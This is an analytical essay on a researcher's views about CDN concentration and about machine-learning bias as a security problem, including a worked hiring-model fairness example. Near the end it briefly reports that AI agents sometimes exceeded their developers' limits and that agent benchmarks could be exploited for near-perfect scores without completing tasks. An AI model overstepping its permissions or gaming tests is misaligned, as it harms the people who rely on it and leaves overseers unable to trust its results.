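Democracies are adding to the second kind. Marcus, Bogucki and Griffith (2026) find in *The benefits and costs of website-blocking legislation* that EU countries have passed mutually inconsistent blocking rules, mainly against piracy. The Internet Society warns on its *Internet Fragmentation* page that a new European service for looking up website names could be used to moderate content if governments made it mandatory. In *Infrastructural power*, Ortiz Freuler (2025) groups the ways states now use control points into six strategies,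 including subsidizing new connections that bypass someone else's.

TorrentFreak's *Cloudflare Tells U.S. Govt That Foreign Site Blocking Efforts Are Digital Trade Barriers* reports that Cloudflare, a CDN, objects to a French anti-piracy bill that could lead to automatic blocking of IP addresses. Many unrelated sites can share one CDN address, so blocking a pirate site could also block a shelter's site. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in making this argument, but the technical point is correct.

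### Break it up, nationalize it, or build another one

In 2021 Merrill proposed three remedies that are hard to combine. In June he told Synack that the government could break up the CDN market and would have "a really great security reason" to do it. Minutes later, when a host asked what he would recommend to Congress, he said he would nationalize Cloudflare. By December he doubted that the existing internet was worth saving and wanted towns and cities to build their own.

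A breakup would make it easier for a site that one company had dropped to find another provider. This includes sites like Kiwi Farms, whose victims were safer when a single company could seriously disrupt the site. The effect on outages is less certain. Splitting Cloudflare's 2021 share into pieces the size of Fastly would have produced sixteen companies, each able to cause an outage like Fastly's. Each outage would be less severe than losing all of Cloudflare, but outages might happen more often.

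Protection from attacks is the bigger difficulty. In 2000 a sixteen-year-old took down CNN, Yahoo and Amazon by flooding them with traffic, and Merrill credits companies like Cloudflare with largely ending that threat. Merrill and Narechania warn that in a split market each CDN might see only part of an attack. They suggest that smaller CDNs could share data or jointly train the software that detects attacks. That could work, but rivals would have to share quickly and honestly, and the larger ones would have little reason to. Without sharing, customers would gradually return to whichever company saw the most traffic.

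Nationalizing Cloudflare would avoid splitting up the protection it provides. Merrill told Synack that he would run the company as a public utility and treat its security as seriously as a nuclear reactor's, though he thought this was "never going to happen" in the US. But the software would still have bugs, and a publicly owned Cloudflare could have made the same mistake with a file that the company made in November 2025.

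Nationalization would also put the service in the hands of the government whose power over domain names Merrill criticizes. American voters would gain some say over it, but a reader in Ghana would not, and Russia and China would have a better argument for leaving. Merrill seems to have recognized the difficulty. In a margin note in the December paper, he stood by nationalization. Yet when a student suggested making companies more democratic from within, as German firms do by putting workers on their boards, he asked how anyone would get there, whether it would mean "storming Cloudflare," and whether a crowd or the FBI would do it.

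The public CDN that Merrill and Narechania suggested in 2023 is a more sensible version of the idea. The government would run one CDN to compete with the private ones, and the First Amendment would bar it from favoring some lawful opinions over others. Website owners who distrusted the government could stay with a private CDN. But the public CDN would have to be good at stopping attacks, and it would start with no customers, so its operators would have little traffic to learn from.

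Merrill also imagined local internets, networks that communities own and govern and that connect selectively to the global internet and to one another. His examples included a street network in Havana, the volunteer-run NYC Mesh in New York, and Guifi.net in Catalonia, which linked about 37,000 machines. In the paper's question-and-answer section, a colleague asked whether security might be too big a job for a community in Catalonia. Merrill said he couldn't claim that local internets would be safer by default. But he pointed out that today's internet is insecure by design, since networks still can't properly verify the routes that other networks announce. It is also the same everywhere, so an attacker who finds one flaw can use it on everybody.

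The second point is good, but local ownership doesn't guarantee variety. Merrill gives a counterexample in a footnote: thousands of organizations ran their own Microsoft email servers, and a single bug exposed them all. Two towns that buy the same router have the same problem. A town network would also struggle to withstand a flood of traffic from abroad unless it cut its outside links, which would take its residents offline.

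In a shorter reply to Mueller, Merrill wrote "I don't disagree!" and asked which parts of the network everyone really needs to share. He listed names and addresses among the candidates but left the question open. If Mueller is right about the value of a global network, residents will want nearly all of it. NYC Mesh is popular because it gets people onto the ordinary internet at a lower price. It replaces the local internet provider, the kind of company Merrill had told his readers to forget about. But when its members open the shelter's website, the name still comes from the .org registry and the page may still come from Cloudflare.

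## Machine learning as a security problem

Merrill told Synack in June 2021 that two problems kept him up at night: the concentration of CDNs and bias in machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples. He grouped problems of bias and fairness together as "machine learning failures."

His argument starts with how a system picks up bias. If a company trains a hiring system on the decisions of managers who undervalued women, the system will learn to undervalue them too. Amazon developed hiring algorithms that were biased against women, and *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022) describes a university course that used them as an example. Gaps in the data also cause bias. A system trained on too few photographs of Black people will be bad at recognizing them.

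Merrill said there were subtler forms but didn't describe them. One example comes from American health care, where an algorithm used patients' spending as a stand-in for how much care they needed. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, researchers compared its risk scores with the health histories of almost 50,000 patients and found that Black patients tended to get lower scores. Black and white patients who spent the same amount had different needs, partly because more of the Black patients' spending went on things like emergency visits for diabetes.

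Merrill had watched Berkeley students, some with PhDs, go to work on machine learning at big technology companies. He said they knew that algorithms could be biased but would not know how to find out whether a given algorithm was biased against Black people. Nobody was training people to find such failures, he said, and "it is nobody's job to find them." Because he expected machine learning to be everywhere, he concluded that "the future of cybersecurity broadly is the future of machine learning."

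That last step is the weakest, because machine learning could spread everywhere, and bias with it, and bias might still be a problem for statisticians or employment lawyers. Merrill also said that the only tools for thinking about this future came from a research community called Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning. That was too narrow even in 2021, when other researchers were already studying how attackers could fool a model or extract its training data.

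### Testing a hiring model

An invented example shows why a capable engineer might not be able to answer Merrill's question. A model screens job applicants and accepts 80 of 100 qualified men and 50 of 100 qualified women. It wrongly rejects 20% of the men and 50% of the women, so a qualified woman is two and a half times as likely to lose out. With 100 people in each group, chance is a very unlikely explanation. (If the tester had only ten of each, and the model accepted eight men and five women, it could easily be chance.)

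But suppose 100 unqualified men and 100 unqualified women also applied, and the model accepted 10 of the men and 40 of the women.

| Measure | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qualified applicants rejected | 20 of 100 (20%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Unqualified applicants accepted | 10 of 100 (10%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| All applicants accepted | 90 of 200 (45%) | 90 of 200 (45%) |
| Accepted applicants who are qualified | 80 of 90 (89%) | 50 of 90 (56%) |

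The model is much worse at judging women, yet it accepts men and women at the same rate. American regulators have long looked at this overall rate. Under the "four-fifths rule" in federal guidelines from 1978, they generally treat a group's acceptance rate as evidence of discrimination if it is below 80% of the highest group's. Here the ratio is 100%, so a tester who relied on the rule would pass a model that turns away half of the qualified women.

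The tester could ask for a model that does equally well on every row, but that is usually impossible. Suppose 100 of the 200 men are qualified but only 50 of the 200 women, and a better model rejects 20% of qualified applicants and accepts 10% of unqualified ones in both groups. It accepts 90 men, of whom 80 (89%) are qualified, and 55 women, of whom 40 (73%) are qualified, so an employer has reason to trust the model less when it picks a woman. *Embedded EthiCS* (2018) describes a course module that taught students an "impossibility" result of this kind, published by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan in 2016. If two groups differ in how many people are qualified, no model that makes mistakes can equalize all these measures at once. Somebody has to decide which mistakes matter most, and a rejected woman may well disagree with an employer who is worried about bad hires.

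The tester also has to choose which groups to compare. If the first model accepted 45 of the 60 qualified women under forty and 5 of the 40 older ones, the younger women would do nearly as well as the men (75% against 80%), but only 12.5% of the older women would be accepted. Comparing men with women would reveal a gap, but not that it mostly affects older women. Nobody could find that out if the company never recorded applicants' ages.

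The choice of data is the hardest, because somebody has to decide who was qualified. Suppose the tester uses managers' ratings, and the managers rated the men correctly but recognized only 60 of the 100 qualified women. The model learned from those ratings, and it accepts 48 of the 60 women and 2 of the other 40, so it still accepts only 50 of the 100. But the tester counts only the 60 as qualified and finds an acceptance rate of 80%, the same as for the men. The test doesn't show the bias because it relies on the same ratings the model learned from. To find the bias, the tester needs evidence of ability that didn't come from those managers, and there may be none for people the company never hired. The health researchers could find their problem because they had patients' histories to compare with the scores.

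Standard test data can mislead too. Berkeley Science Review's *All's not fair in data and AI* (2021) describes a dataset for predicting whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. The data was so skewed that algorithms trained on it were particularly likely to predict that someone earned less. Ding, one of the Berkeley researchers who extended the dataset with more census data, noted that certain changes to the dataset could reverse conclusions about an algorithm's bias.

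So Merrill was right that the question is hard for engineers, but teaching them the statistics would only partly solve the problem. An engineer who understands every row of the table still can't say which row the company should rely on when deciding whether to use the model.

### Was it really nobody's job?

"Nobody" was an exaggeration in 2021. The module in *Embedded EthiCS* had already asked students to design a fair hiring algorithm and defend their choices. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018), a report on a meeting of about fifty experts, describes how fairness had grown from a niche topic into a major subfield with its own conference. The report also says the field's basic science was still "in a nascent state."

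New America's *Grantee Spotlight* (2021), published two months before Merrill's interview, describes a Berkeley campus group preparing students for research on algorithmic fairness through workshops, lectures and days spent shadowing professionals. Much of this was introductory, though. In a complaint similar to Merrill's, Claudia von Vacano, who directed one of the group's partners, said that students had to push against workflows that didn't routinely let them audit machine learning for bias.

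The Daylight Lab's own contribution was MLFailures, its teaching materials on bias in algorithms. Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022), in *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, mention that one of them had built course materials to teach undergraduates and graduate students how to identify and reduce bias. Judging by the order in which they describe themselves, this was Merrill, and the materials were probably MLFailures. Teaching students to test a model is a sensible response to his complaint. One could easily check whether the materials worked by giving students an unfamiliar model before and after the course and asking them whom it treats badly.

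*Seeing Like a Toolkit* is about what happens after the training. In May and June 2021, around the time of the Synack interview, Wong and colleagues collected toolkits that promised to help people build AI ethically. They took some from recent research papers and found others by searching Google as a working developer might. They dropped 30 of the 57 they found, mostly because the toolkits lacked specific guidance, showed little sign of use, or weren't meant for people who build or use AI. Technology companies had helped make 16 of the remaining 27. Eleven included open-source code, and others came as worksheets, checklists or cards.

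Software for measuring bias already existed when Merrill said engineers couldn't test for it. One toolkit, Audit-AI, took its definition of fairness from the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Wong and colleagues point out that its makers didn't ask whether a definition from American employment law made sense elsewhere.

Their main finding is that most toolkits treated ethics as technical work for individual engineers and data scientists, even when the makers wrote that fairness was also a social problem. Many toolkits told developers to consult the people a system might harm, but they rarely explained how to find those people and gave them little chance to shape the design. One toolkit, meant for governments and other organizations that buy or use AI systems, called for "power-aware" work with communities without explaining how to address power. The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit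 was a partial exception because it gave citizens questions to ask officials and vendors.

Wong and colleagues also noticed that some toolkit makers wrote about "harms" to people affected by a system, while others wrote about "risks," often to the company's finances or reputation. This difference can affect whom the work protects. An employer could run the same test on the hiring model to address either concern, but one that mainly fears a lawsuit may stop as soon as the model satisfies the four-fifths rule.

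The sample can't show how common these problems are, because Wong and colleagues chose the toolkits for variety. They also studied the toolkits' contents rather than teams using them, so they could have missed gaps that a good team would fill itself. Still, their study improves on what Merrill said in the interview. An engineer may know how to find bias but have no power to delay the product. Wong and colleagues cite earlier research by Madaio and others, which found that pressure to ship quickly discouraged AI workers from raising ethical concerns. They recommend that toolkit designers treat ethics as a problem for collective action, so that addressing it doesn't depend on one engineer's courage.

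Bias testing has since become more common. In spring 2026, every weekly lab in MIT's *6.390 Introduction to Machine Learning* included a question about social consequences (Kaelbling, Booth and colleagues, 2026). *Making machine learning fair, from the data to the guarantee* (2026) calls fairness a software-engineering problem as well as an ethical one, and describes a method for finding which step of data preparation introduced a bias. In 2023, the MacArthur Foundation gave a four-year, $500,000 grant to a Berkeley lab that publishes case studies of algorithm audits (MacArthur Foundation, *University of California, Berkeley, Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences*).

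Some laws now require audits. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, also requires checks for bias in the data behind hiring systems. Its requirements take effect in stages over several years.

Someone is therefore now responsible for finding machine learning failures, at least in New York hiring. But for a tool that accepts or rejects people, the city's audit compares overall acceptance rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. The overall acceptance rate is the only row of the table on which the invented model looks perfect. The law also doesn't require a comparison by age, so the audit could miss the older women as well.

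### The Terminator and the mind-reading machine

Merrill told Synack that people were well attuned to the "Terminator threat model," in which machines turn on humanity, but not to the "racist algorithm threat model." He added that those who did know about racist algorithms weren't putting nearly enough work into the problem.

His dissertation, *Mind-Reading and Telepathy for Beginners and Intermediates* (2018), suggests one reason. It reports controlled experiments in which people drew conclusions about someone's mind from basic signals such as heart rate, and let those conclusions affect their decisions about others. Merrill then used a working brain-computer interface to study software engineers' beliefs. The engineers had different ideas about what a mind is, but they shared a belief that machines can and will read it. People fear brain scanners but are indifferent to GPS, and the Terminator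 and the racist algorithm fit the same pattern, in which a vivid story from science fiction gets more attention than a dull system already in use.

In the abstract of a 2018 talk at Simon Fraser University, Merrill called engineers' capacity to speculate an undervalued resource in security. Role-playing methods like Adversary Personas are based on this idea.

A fear dismissed as science fiction may become realistic as technology improves. Merrill said in 2021 that a brain scanner can't tell what someone is thinking. In 2023 researchers at the University of Texas at Austin used brain scans to recover the gist of stories people were listening to, although each volunteer first had to spend many hours in the scanner. That result undercut Merrill's categorical claim, but location data is still the more serious threat for nearly everyone.

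The Terminator scenario has changed in a similar way. In 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, sometimes went beyond the limits their developers had set. This is far from machines turning on humanity, but it makes control of AI a practical security problem. Anyone who used Merrill's 2021 ranking to set a security budget today would probably spend too little on it.

His criticism of how security people think has held up better than his ranking. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) compare AI systems to human insiders, such as employees who misuse their access. They see no meaningful exchange between the people who develop AI and the people who protect organizations from their own staff, even though organizations are giving AI work that people used to do. An AI agent with a company login is more like the abusive husband with his wife's passcode than a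 stranger breaking in. A team that prepared only for strangers would be poorly equipped to deal with the agent or the husband.

Good tests are lacking for AI agents as well as for bias. According to the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026), Berkeley researchers found that eight of the most prominent benchmarks for AI agents could be exploited to get near-perfect scores without completing any tasks. A company can employ people to test its agents and still learn very little from the results.

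None of this makes biased algorithms less harmful than they were in 2021. In *Are large language models worth it?*, Carlini (2025) considers both the harms AI is already causing and its possible future consequences. A company that lets an agent screen job applicants can hardly avoid doing the same, because the agent might exceed its permissions or discriminate against older women, and the company would need to test for both.

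Merrill may have changed his mind about the ranking. A brief search found no statement by him on AI after April 2023, when *Seeing Like a Toolkit* appeared in a journal. His undated Dark Reading biography covers his work on the internet and doesn't mention AI.

### Should security teams handle bias?

The best argument for Merrill's position is practical. Security teams at large companies usually have budgets, test products before release, and can sometimes stop a launch, which the engineers Wong and colleagues had in mind often can't do.

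Bias can also be a security vulnerability in the ordinary sense. A phone that unlocks by recognizing its owner's face might wrongly accept a stranger once in 10,000 attempts if the owner is white, but once in 500 if the owner is Black, because its makers trained it on too few Black faces. A thief would then be twenty times as likely to get into a Black owner's phone, which any security team would call a bug. Harvard Magazine's *Understanding AI Vulnerabilities* likewise describes bias as compounding the other risks of AI systems. Security measures can also be biased, as when a CDN treats all visitors from Ghana as suspicious.

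The hiring model is different because nobody is attacking it, so a security team looking for an attacker might reasonably conclude that it had nothing to do. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, distinguishes AI systems that misbehave without an adversary from those that misbehave because an attacker crafted inputs to get a particular result. The two problems need different remedies. Attackers change their methods when a company blocks them, so defenders have to keep watching for new methods, whereas a company that finds its managers' old ratings were unfair can discard those ratings.

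Security people are also used to working on problems that everyone agrees are flaws. No phone owner wants strangers to unlock the phone, but people can reasonably disagree about which row of the hiring table matters most, and knowing how to stop intruders doesn't qualify anyone to settle that disagreement. Security teams also often keep a flaw secret until they have fixed it, so that attackers can't use it, but the women whom the model rejected need to hear about the flaw at once to challenge the decision.

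Merrill would probably reply that he wanted to change who does security as well as what they do. He told Synack that women, and women of color in particular, dominated fairness research, and he hoped that students of color would see people like themselves there and follow them into security. His host, who had just watched *Coded Bias*, a documentary featuring several of these researchers, suggested that they may have noticed the bias because it affected them. If so, a company that made its existing security team responsible for bias would be relying on people less likely to notice it.

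A company could instead have its security team run the tests and let that team delay a release. People outside the team, including some who represent job applicants, would decide which errors are tolerable. The hard part would be involving those people and giving them real authority, and Wong and colleagues found that the toolkits helped least with this.
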